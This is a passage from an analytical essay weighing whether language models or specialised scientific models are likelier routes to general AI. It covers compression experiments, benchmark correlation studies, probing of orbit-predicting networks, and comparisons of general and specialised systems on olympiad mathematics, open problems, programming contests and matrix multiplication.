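They measured this by compression, which is closely related to prediction. The compression method, arithmetic coding, starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probability the model gives each possible next byte. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual byte, then repeats the process within that part for each byte that follows. Any number in the final range identifies the whole file. If the model predicts well, the final range is wide and a short number is enough. A byte with probability *p* takes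 −log₂ *p* bits, which is the same loss that language models are trained to reduce.

A pixel in a greyscale picture has 256 possible values. A model with no information about pictures gives each value a probability of 1/256 and needs 8 bits to store the pixel, so it saves no space. A model that gives the right value a probability of 1/16 needs 4 bits, and if it does this for every pixel, it halves the file size.

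Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress small patches of photographs and short clips of people reading aloud. It reduced the pictures to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%, according to their results table (their abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%). PNG, a standard image format, reduced the pictures to 58.5%, and FLAC, a standard audio format, reduced the speech to 30.3%. At 48.0%, Chinchilla gave the correct pixel value an average probability of about 1 in 14 (geometric mean). Its weights stayed fixed, so it must have learned the patterns of each sample as it went along. As expected, it could not compress random data.

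### Did the text teach the model to do this?

The comparison leaves out the size of the model, which is needed to decompress the files. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes and each data set only one, so with the model included, the "compressed" pictures are about 140 times their original size. This makes Chinchilla impractical for compressing files, but it matters less when the results are used as evidence of what the model learned from text.

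The results for small models are a bigger problem for the AGI-complete claim. Delétang and colleagues trained one with 3.2 million parameters on Wikipedia alone. It compressed Wikipedia text to 17% of its size, but made the pictures and the speech more than twice as large. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues trained small models on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or a mixture. Models trained on text alone still could not beat the standard formats on pictures or sound. A model trained on all three did nearly as well on each as models trained on that kind alone. At this scale, models became broad because they were trained on each kind of data, and learning language did not enable them to compress the other kinds well.

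Larger models do not always transfer well either. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) tested Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion parameters, on 12 sets of recordings. It beat FLAC on only one, a set of low-quality clips of spoken digits. The same model had beaten FLAC in the 2023 experiment, which also used low-quality audio. On a set of higher-quality speech recordings, Llama 2 compressed the files by a factor of 1.64, compared with 1.74 for FLAC and 2.11 for a model with only 90 million parameters trained on audio.

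Some of the weakness comes from forcing pictures and sound into a text format. In *LUMI*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of several language models fixed and trained small modules to feed in pixel values directly and read out a probability for each of the 256 possible values. These systems compressed photographs, medical scans and satellite images at competitive rates. What the models had learned from text was apparently useful for images, although the added modules had to be trained on images first. Goldblum and colleagues found that even language models with random weights favour simple sequences, so some of the benefit may come from the network's design rather than from training on text.

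### One factor behind many scores

If broad training improves many abilities together, a model that does well on one test should tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found this pattern across 17 benchmarks. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

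Epoch uses this pattern in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places the capability of each model, *C*, and the difficulty of each benchmark, *D*, on the same scale. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *s* sets how steep the curve is for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *s* is 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one 10 points below it should score 12%.

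Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single value of *C* for each model predicts its scores very well across 39 benchmarks. The predictions would be poor if a model's abilities were unrelated. "Claudiness", named after Anthropic's Claude models, is the main pattern left in the scores after removing general capability.

Other researchers have used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for many correlated scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70%, and also finds two smaller factors distinguishable from chance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts it at 90%,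 but covers only 19 models and five benchmarks.

Studies disagree on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found a single factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation, while a 2023 study led by Burnell found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, which may not cover all the abilities that matter.

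Even a single strong factor would not prove that learning carries over from one ability to another. Newer models are usually larger and train on more data of every kind, and Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Height, vocabulary and running speed would also be correlated among children aged five to fifteen, but learning words doesn't make a child taller. The tests may also overlap, as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* acknowledges. Where they overlap less, the correlation can disappear. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge.

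A common factor also describes differences between models, not how any one of them works. Suppose a company sold a thousand separate specialists as one product and improved all of them every year. The product's scores on different tasks would rise together, even though no specialist had learned from another. We would therefore expect a common factor from Ngo's generalisation-based route, but the task-based route could produce one too.

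### People can think without language

Some people with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Musser raises this as a problem for the AGI-complete claim, because it suggests that human language is separate from much of human thought. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities. Researchers could test this by disabling parts of a network to see whether its grammar and arithmetic can fail independently.

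The objection is also about the ability to use language, whereas a model learns from what people have written. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, point out that chimpanzees and crows make tools without complex language. They credit writing with letting huge communities share knowledge that no individual could gather alone. If they are right, thinking doesn't depend on language, but text records a lot of what thinking has produced. A model that learns to predict the next line of a proof may learn some mathematics from it, whether or not the mathematician thought in words. So the brain-damage cases, though good evidence that intelligence can exist without language, are weak evidence that a machine can't acquire intelligence from text.

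### What text leaves out

LeCun instead objects that text omits much of what people know about the physical world. Text also omits some social knowledge. According to O'Reilly's article, few texts state that selling your children is a bad idea, presumably because everybody knows it. GPT-3 still pointed out that it is illegal in most countries, so a model can sometimes infer an unwritten rule from a written one. This is less likely to work for physical knowledge, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

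Agüera y Arcas accepts part of this objection. His claim covers only what people can do at a keyboard, which includes any job they can do from home but not walking a dog or folding laundry. This might be enough for AGI as Morris and colleagues define it, since they leave out physical tasks. Pothos and Widdows require more, and attribute chatbots' current limits to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness.

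The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports a broader reply from Agüera y Arcas, that computation is the basis of intelligence in all living things. If so, a machine may not need a body to be intelligent, but it still needs data about the world. AlphaFold, for example, learned about protein structures from measured coordinates. People have written a great deal about proteins, but a model can't recover those coordinates from prose that doesn't contain them.

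### Is it still a language model?

Most leading models now train on images as well as text, and on code and mathematics with reinforcement learning. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that they can also use other programs to make up for their weaknesses. When a model succeeds at an unfamiliar task, it is therefore hard to know how much learning language contributed. Even Chinchilla's training text included material from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

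The clearest evidence for language therefore comes from older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were broad but not very skilled. Text probably accounts for much of the range of requests that a chatbot can attempt, and later training for much of its skill. To separate these effects, researchers would need large models that differ only in their training data. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues compared models trained on seven mixtures of text, images and audio, but the models were tiny by today's standards.

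### Did language models delay AGI?

In a 2024 interview, François Chollet said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He argued that language models were a dead end on the way to AGI and took funding from other approaches.

Afifi-Sabet adds that no language model has come close to succeeding on Chollet's ARC tests, but GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since made that statement out of date. The scores also make it hard to call the systems developers now build a "dead end". Chollet could reply that Astra owes its success to reinforcement learning and memory software, not next-word prediction. He may be right, but developers added those methods to language models, so the money spent on language models does not look wasted.

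The size of the supposed delay is harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the money had gone elsewhere. But Chollet's estimate of five to ten years is much more plausible if AGI is still a long way off. If AGI arrives in 2030, a neglected approach would have had to produce it between 2020 and 2025, which is before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 or within about three years of it. That is implausible. If AGI arrives in 2045, the approach would have had until at least 2035, which is easier to believe.

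## Do scientific models learn anything that carries beyond their own task?

Chollet believes language models have taken money from better routes to AGI. If so, specialised scientific models could be one of those routes. AlphaFold 2 scores close to zero on most scales of generality. A system that scores badly today can still lead to a general one, but only if what it learns is useful for more than its own task.

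### The case for scientific models

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind research scientist who co-founded Unreasonable Labs, considers language models unreliable about cause and effect, according to Huxiu's *深度对话：AI for Science 爆发了，但真正的天花板还没到* (2026), an account of a podcast interview with him. Their answers may change when a user rewords a question or reorders its parts, even if the meaning stays the same. Cao thinks judgements about causes should come from a model of the underlying physical process. Learning from measurements, as AlphaFold 2 did, might therefore matter for general intelligence. A network trained only on measurements can't be misled by wording, though it can still mistake a coincidence in its data for a cause.

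Scientific models also produce new knowledge. Nielsen describes a 2022 study that compared AlphaFold's predictions for 904 human proteins with structures determined in laboratories by nuclear magnetic resonance. The predictions were usually more accurate. It is hard to see how a model could have learned to do this from articles about proteins.

Doing science also seems to require much of what people mean by general intelligence. A researcher has to read the literature, notice an anomaly, think of an explanation, design an experiment that could refute it, and work out what went wrong when the results make no sense. If developers train a system to do all of this, they may end up with a general problem-solver even if they didn't intend to build one.

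That is a good argument about systems that do research, but AlphaFold makes only one kind of prediction, which a biologist can use in research. Cao similarly compares general models such as GPT and Gemini to the head of a laboratory, because they accept nearly any input and can direct the whole process. He compares models such as AlphaFold to experts who accept only one format. If he is right, the argument from the demands of science favours general models.

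The case for systems like AlphaFold therefore depends on whether a model that learns to predict measurements also learns the principles behind them. The history of astronomy gives some reason for hope. Johannes Kepler found geometric patterns that predicted the positions of the planets, and Isaac Newton later found the law of gravity behind them, which also applies to tides and falling apples.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

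Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the Newtonian mechanics behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. It had 109 million parameters and was trained on no text, so it was a specialised scientific model despite its design. On new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet would stay where it was.

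Good predictions don't show how the network makes them. To find out, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it learned new tasks from a few examples. With so little data, a network has to rely on its own assumptions, and one that had learned Newton's mechanics should base them on masses, distances and velocities. They trained 100 copies of the network further, each on 100 examples of a different quantity calculated from those variables. The copies often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

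They also trained the network to predict gravitational force. Newton's law is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the network 1% of the true forces on the planets in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test on 10,000 systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. They repeated this for five random samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was

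F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. For comparison, they tried a very simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and based each prediction on the two most similar cases it had seen. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave Newton's law all five times.

The simple method had an advantage. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a star, so the network couldn't work out a planet's mass from its positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the visible motion. The implied law was still wrong, with force proportional to m₁ ÷ e^r.

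### The same task for language models

Vafa and colleagues gave a similar but smaller task to three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, gave a number for each of ten positions, and asked for the other 440 numbers. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces.

The blanks in the sample prompt are easy to fill in for anyone who thinks of gravity. The planet at (−26.06, −7.01) has the number 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying that number by the planet's squared distance from the sun (26.06² + 7.01², or about 728) gives 0.0212. The same calculation for the next number in the prompt also gives 0.0212. A model could therefore fill in every blank by dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance.

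Most of the language models' predictions were poor, although the formulas fitted to them were simpler than those fitted to the specialised network's predictions. All three models could presumably have recited Newton's law, so knowing a law from text did not ensure that they would use it. The test is weak evidence about today's chatbots because it covered only five solar systems and developers have released several generations of models since.

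*AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries*, an article about the study in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that it would be "a big setback to the AGI dream" if AI models can predict orbits without learning Newton's laws. But the network with the five wrong laws was trained only on orbits, so the result counts at least as much against specialised scientific models as against chatbots.

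### Learning just enough

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why this happens. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on the moves of 20 million games, and nearly every next move the networks suggested was legal. When they trained the networks further to reproduce the board, the networks often put pieces in the wrong places, but the resulting boards still allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seem to have learned only as much about the board as they needed to choose a legal move. Similarly, a network that predicts orbits may learn only enough physics to find the planet's next position.

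The networks still learned something useful for other tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to judge which colour had more pieces on an Othello board. It was right 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, compared with 75.4% if it started from scratch. What a model learns can therefore help with a new task even if the model hasn't learned the whole structure behind its data, although here both tasks were about Othello.

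### Was the law in the network after all?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions in the orbit experiment. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which intervals were close together, so it had to learn the layout of space from scratch. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned this layout only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could not calculate a force that depends on them.

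Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training so that the network would learn to cope with its own small errors. They then tested what it had learned with linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the activity inside a network. When given the last 100 positions, the network had learned Kepler's solution. The probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, but recovered the force less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9 (1 is perfect).

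When Liu and colleagues let the network see only the last two positions, the R² for force rose to about 0.999. The reason is that, over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, but one given only two has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force.

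The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because using many positions reduces the effect of noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's. Liu and colleagues got Newton's method only by limiting the network to two positions, which made its predictions worse. They chose that limit because they knew the form of Newton's mechanics. They also made the problem easier by giving every simulated star the same mass.

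Their assumption is still much weaker than those behind an earlier success. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a network that led researchers to Newton's formula for gravity from the observed paths of the Sun, planets and moons, but the network needed Newton's second and third laws of motion built in. Like the geometry built into AlphaFold 2, those laws are useful only within their own field.

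Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They argue that the extra training changed the network's weights and overwrote the physics it was supposed to detect. They instead kept the weights fixed and tested linear probes on simulations with conditions outside the range of the training data. They report correlations above 0.90 between the probes' predictions and the true physical quantities, including a force that follows Newton's inverse-square law. After further training, the correlation could fall to about 0.05.

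They also found that further training made one network look better than it was. The network had been trained on simulated supernovae but predicted them badly, and the probes detected little physics in it. After further training it still gave seemingly accurate estimates of energy, apparently because the extra training had taught it the answer.

Some of the physics they recovered is less impressive than it sounds. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the probe led to the formula *energy ≈ 1.48 × pressure*, close to the true factor of 1.5. But pressure was one of the network's inputs, so the formula only multiplies an input by a constant.

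Both replies are good evidence that orbit networks learn some physics, but weaker evidence that this physics would help with a new problem. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a probe finds the force only if a researcher already knows to look for it. Finding the force also doesn't show that the network uses it. If Internò and colleagues are right, the usual way of adapting a network to a new task can erase the knowledge that was supposed to carry over.

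Networks can learn general rules under the right conditions. Nielsen describes a small network that Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum trained to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours. At first it memorised the examples and failed on new ones. After much more training on the same data, it switched to a method based on combining waves, which worked on sums it had not seen. The training penalised large weights, and the general method needed smaller weights than memorising did. A similar penalty might help a scientific model find simpler laws, although the rule this network learned covered only one kind of addition.

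### How far does the learning reach?

AlphaFold's design can generalise a long way within protein folding. The OpenFold researchers removed 95% of the broad classes of protein shape from the training data and retrained their near-copy of AlphaFold 2. According to Nielsen, it still did about as well as the first AlphaFold, which would have made it the best system in the world a couple of years before AlphaFold 2. The network must have learned something general about how protein chains fold, since it had no examples of most kinds of shape.

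AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, covers a much wider range of molecules than AlphaFold 2. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The designers changed the inputs and parts of the network, then trained it on structures that included the new types of molecule. Its breadth therefore came from direct training, as Gato's did, rather than from AlphaFold 2 generalising to unfamiliar molecules. Its output is still only coordinates and estimates of confidence in them.

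Genome models provide better evidence of transfer. Evo 2 learns to predict DNA sequences from the genomes of many kinds of organisms, including bacteria, plants and animals. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can predict the functions of DNA, RNA and proteins without training on those tasks. One way is to compare the probabilities the model gives a sequence with and without a mutation. If the mutated version is much less probable, evolution has probably tended to remove such changes, so the mutation may well be harmful.

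The earlier Evo model also generated new versions of CRISPR-Cas, the molecular machinery that biologists use to edit genes, and some of them worked in laboratory tests. Each design required a protein and a piece of RNA that work together, although the model had learned from DNA.

Evo seems to be broad for the same reason a chatbot is. DNA encodes both RNA and proteins, so a model can predict it better by learning about all three, much as a language model can predict text better by learning about many subjects. What Evo 2 learns does transfer between tasks, but only those that depend on what DNA records, so it cannot apply what it learns about genes to weather forecasting, for example.

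Physics models can transfer what they learn across the traditional boundaries between branches of physics. Zhang and colleagues describe multiple physics pretraining, in which one model learns to predict several physical systems. This improved predictions in various applications with little further training. Walrus, a 2025 model, extends the idea to a range of fluid-like systems, including plasmas and some astrophysical gases. Such systems often follow similar equations, so it makes sense that learning about one would help with another. However, the task stays much the same across these systems, because the model always predicts what comes next from a series of snapshots.

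OmniJet-α, a model for particle physics, transfers what it has learned to more than one task, so each new task requires less training. But all of its tasks involve data from particle collisions.

Models not specialised for science can also learn physics from data. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) finds that video models trained only to predict pixels learn to reproduce physical laws "to varying degrees". *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) tested models built to work with any table of numbers. These models had never trained on a physical law, but they filled gaps in physical data well. However, they showed no sign of using the units. A physicist can rule out many wrong formulas from the units alone, because a correct formula cannot add a length to a time.

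Nielsen predicted in 2023 that large models trained on text, images, code and genetic data together would gradually overtake special-purpose systems. He noted that AlphaFold 2 benefits from learning to fill in missing parts of genetic sequences, which are far more plentiful than measured protein structures. If he is right, scientific data may be important for building AGI even if AGI doesn't develop from a specialised scientific model.

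### Could a machine have found general relativity?

Some researchers would rather judge a system by whether it can make a great discovery. Demis Hassabis has proposed training a system only on knowledge from before general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915, and seeing whether the system could come up with the theory.

General relativity needed a new concept. Newton had described gravity as a force between masses, and Einstein redescribed it as the curvature of space and time. Cao divides this sort of discovery into three steps. For example, a person sees people pushing carts, forms the idea of a force, and turns it into a law such as F = ma. He thinks today's AI only recombines concepts it already has, and that forming new ones may be the last step towards AGI.

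Cao suspects that no computer can form an abstract idea such as number from examples. He argues that a language model that had never trained on mathematics could not get the idea from seeing three geese, four birds and five trees. Huxiu reports no experiment to support this. People do form the idea of number, so if Cao is right, the human brain must do something that no computer could imitate, and he has not shown that it does.

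AlphaFold 2 could not take Hassabis's test, because it cannot accept the physics of 1910 as input or produce a theory as output. A model trained on orbits could take a small part of it. Astronomers knew before 1915 that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's law predicts, a difference that Einstein's theory explains. A network trained on precise observations of Mercury might learn the extra turning as one more pattern, just as the network in Vafa and colleagues' experiment learned orbits without learning gravity. Symbolic regression could turn the network's predictions into a formula, but only with variables that researchers supplied, which would not include curved space-time.

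A language model could take the whole test, because both the physics of the time and the answer can be written as text and equations. But existing models have been trained on text about relativity, so developers would have to train a new one only on documents that predate the theory, which are far scarcer than modern text. Panchekha adds in *Can LLMs accelerate science?* that, for the greatest discoveries, scientists of the time could not have written a comprehensible prompt that would lead a language model to the answer. A prompt that mentioned curved space would already contain much of the answer.

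Panchekha tried an easier test that avoids some of these problems. He simulated 30 years of observations of a sun and a Mars-like planet as seen from an Earth-like one, removed the labels, and told ChatGPT Pro that the data came from a "nanocircuit" experiment. The model had to find Kepler's ellipses from data about ten times as precise as Kepler's. After 67 minutes, it had considered a circular orbit around the sun, roughly as Copernicus had proposed, but it did not find the ellipse. Panchekha ran the test only once and says he may have made it too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere.

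Language models have done better on some current research problems. Anthropic (2026) describes a calculation about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Physicists had worked out the answer by hand for small numbers of gluons, but the expressions quickly became enormous. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, identified a pattern and proposed a formula the physicists had not found, which covers any number of gluons. Another version of GPT-5.2, using additional software, then proved the formula in about 12 hours.

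In Anthropic's *vibe physics*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical calculation. He produced a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, but he needed his expertise to catch the model's mistakes, and he concluded that AI was not yet doing science from start to finish. In both cases, people chose the problem, and neither result required a concept as new as curved space-time.

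Hassabis's test would therefore be much harder than these problems. It belongs in the highest of Chen and colleagues' three tiers, and may be too hard to be a minimum standard for AGI.

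## Do general models beat specialised ones in the specialists' own fields?

Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold to argue that specialised models win, but OpenAI is betting on general ones. According to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, calls the company "bitter lesson-pilled", meaning that it expects the best model for any one task to be one that can handle all tasks. The AI researcher Rich Sutton used the phrase "bitter lesson" for a pattern he saw in chess, speech recognition and other fields, where systems improved once researchers stopped building in their own ideas about how to solve the problem.

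General language models now often match or beat one kind of specialised system, language models that developers trained further on a single subject such as medicine. They have not caught up with the other kind, networks trained on measurements, in fields such as weather forecasting. These networks, which include AlphaFold, can't process ordinary language. Both general and specialised systems have won some comparisons, but many of those comparisons use results from different tests taken in different years.

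### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems. People first translated the problems into formal language. The two systems solved four problems for 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days to solve others.

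In 2025, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in natural language, within the students' time limit. Each scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal.

The extra seven points are weak evidence for generality, because the problems were different and the models were a year newer. Specialised systems that tried the 2025 problems offer a fairer comparison. The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025) reports that Aristotle, a specialised system from the start-up Harmonic, also reached gold-medal level. Harmonic says it is aiming for "mathematical superintelligence", not AGI. The timeline on Lean's website lists a silver for another formal system, ByteDance's Seed Prover.

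| System | Year | Kind | Result | Language of the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | Specialised | 28 points, silver level | Formal |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | General | 35 points, gold level | Plain |
| OpenAI's experimental reasoning model | 2025 | General | 35 points, gold level | Plain |
| Aristotle | 2025 | Specialised | Gold level | Formal |
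| Seed Prover | 2025 | Specialised | Silver level | Formal |

In 2025 the best general and specialised systems reached the same medal level. The general models could work from the questions as the students saw them. Aristotle's advantage was that a computer could check its proofs, whereas human graders had to check the general models' proofs. The two kinds of system also overlapped, since AlphaProof started from a pre-trained language model.

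### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians then began to report that general models had solved open problems. In late 2025, a single such report was enough to make the news. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a report by the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt that GPT-5 had solved an open problem on its own, using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry. The result had not yet been peer reviewed.

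Less than a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI said that about 10,000 AI agents running an internal model had proved that it can. The proof relies on an outside force pushing the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, said the problem had "apparently been settled" but that it would take its time reviewing the proof. On 6 October, OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 other open questions.

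The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number (a number with two parts) and returns another. It says that, apart from some trivial cases, the function equals zero only when the first part of the input is one half. The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from the standard estimate.

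Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Lean verifies only the exact statement in the code, so code that proves an easier theorem than its author claims could still pass. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared mathematics library, certified the proof the next day. Their statement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), lists four checks.

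1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

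Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also checked the code himself. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), his records show that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no other unproved assumptions. The verified code also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every wider class to which mathematicians have extended it.

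The logic therefore looks secure, but no person has read the whole argument. Alpöge held back Claude's written version, which runs to more than 250,000 pages. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped with the verification, told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "we just don't know what the proof is". *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that by the end of November one team had compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. The Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute has not decided whether a proof made with AI can win the prize, according to The Week's *What does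 AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

A second claim from the same day is much less certain. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted an AI-assisted paper on a Navier-Stokes fluid that reaches infinite speed without any outside force. Nobody else can fully check it yet because they did not release a data file needed for a key step.

Claude worked on the Riemann proof with Alpöge, a mathematician, and the work did not test it against a specialised prover. A person's judgement about which ideas to pursue can matter a great deal. But Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. This makes it hard to attribute the result to his expertise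 alone. Two years after DeepMind needed specialised systems to reach a silver medal, a general model had helped to settle a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for 167 years.

These general models may also have had specialised training. Some people speculate that OpenAI's 300 solutions were a by-product of reinforcement learning on mathematical problems. If so, the mathematical results are good evidence that one model can be both broad and extremely good at mathematics, but weaker evidence that its breadth caused its mathematical ability.

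It is also unclear whether Claude found a new concept, which Cao considers the hardest part of discovery. OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks at first glance that Claude's proof uses "completely different ingredients" from that one. His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell whether Claude's proof is a conceptual breakthrough or a very large assembly of existing techniques.

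### Programming and algorithms

OpenAI has compared a specialised model with a general one in a programming contest. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, it trained its reasoning model o1 further on programming and designed a procedure for that contest that split each problem into parts, generated thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that behaved alike and chose 50 per problem to submit. This system, o1-ioi, scored 213 points under the contest's rules, roughly the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, enough for gold.

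OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general reasoning model, without the procedure designed for the contest. It scored 396 points with 50 submissions per problem. On the harder problems, o3 had learned on its own to write a slow but simple program and use it to check a faster one, a kind of testing that the engineers had built into o1-ioi by hand.

o3 outperforming a system specialised for contests is a good example of the bitter lesson, but o3 was also a stronger model with more training. The comparison shows that one generation of general progress improved results more than the contest-specific work did. An o3 with its own specialised procedure might have done better still.

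Another comparison comes from multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, which computers do constantly in graphics, simulation and AI. The textbook method for two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on 4×4 matrices if each is split into four 2×2 blocks. Using it once to combine the blocks and again to multiply them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

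DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) was a specialised system that learned to find better methods for multiplying matrices by playing a game in which each move added one multiplication to the method. AlphaEvolve (2025), also from DeepMind, uses general language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best ones become the starting points for further changes.

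| Method | Ordinary or complex numbers | Arithmetic modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen's, used twice | 49 | 49 |
| AlphaTensor | 49 | 47 |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 (complex) | Not applicable |

AlphaTensor's 47 is the lowest figure, but it holds only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Any term that appears twice vanishes there, and a method that depends on this gives wrong answers with ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve's method uses halves, which don't exist modulo 2. So each program has the better result in one number system, and AlphaEvolve's improves on Strassen for complex numbers.

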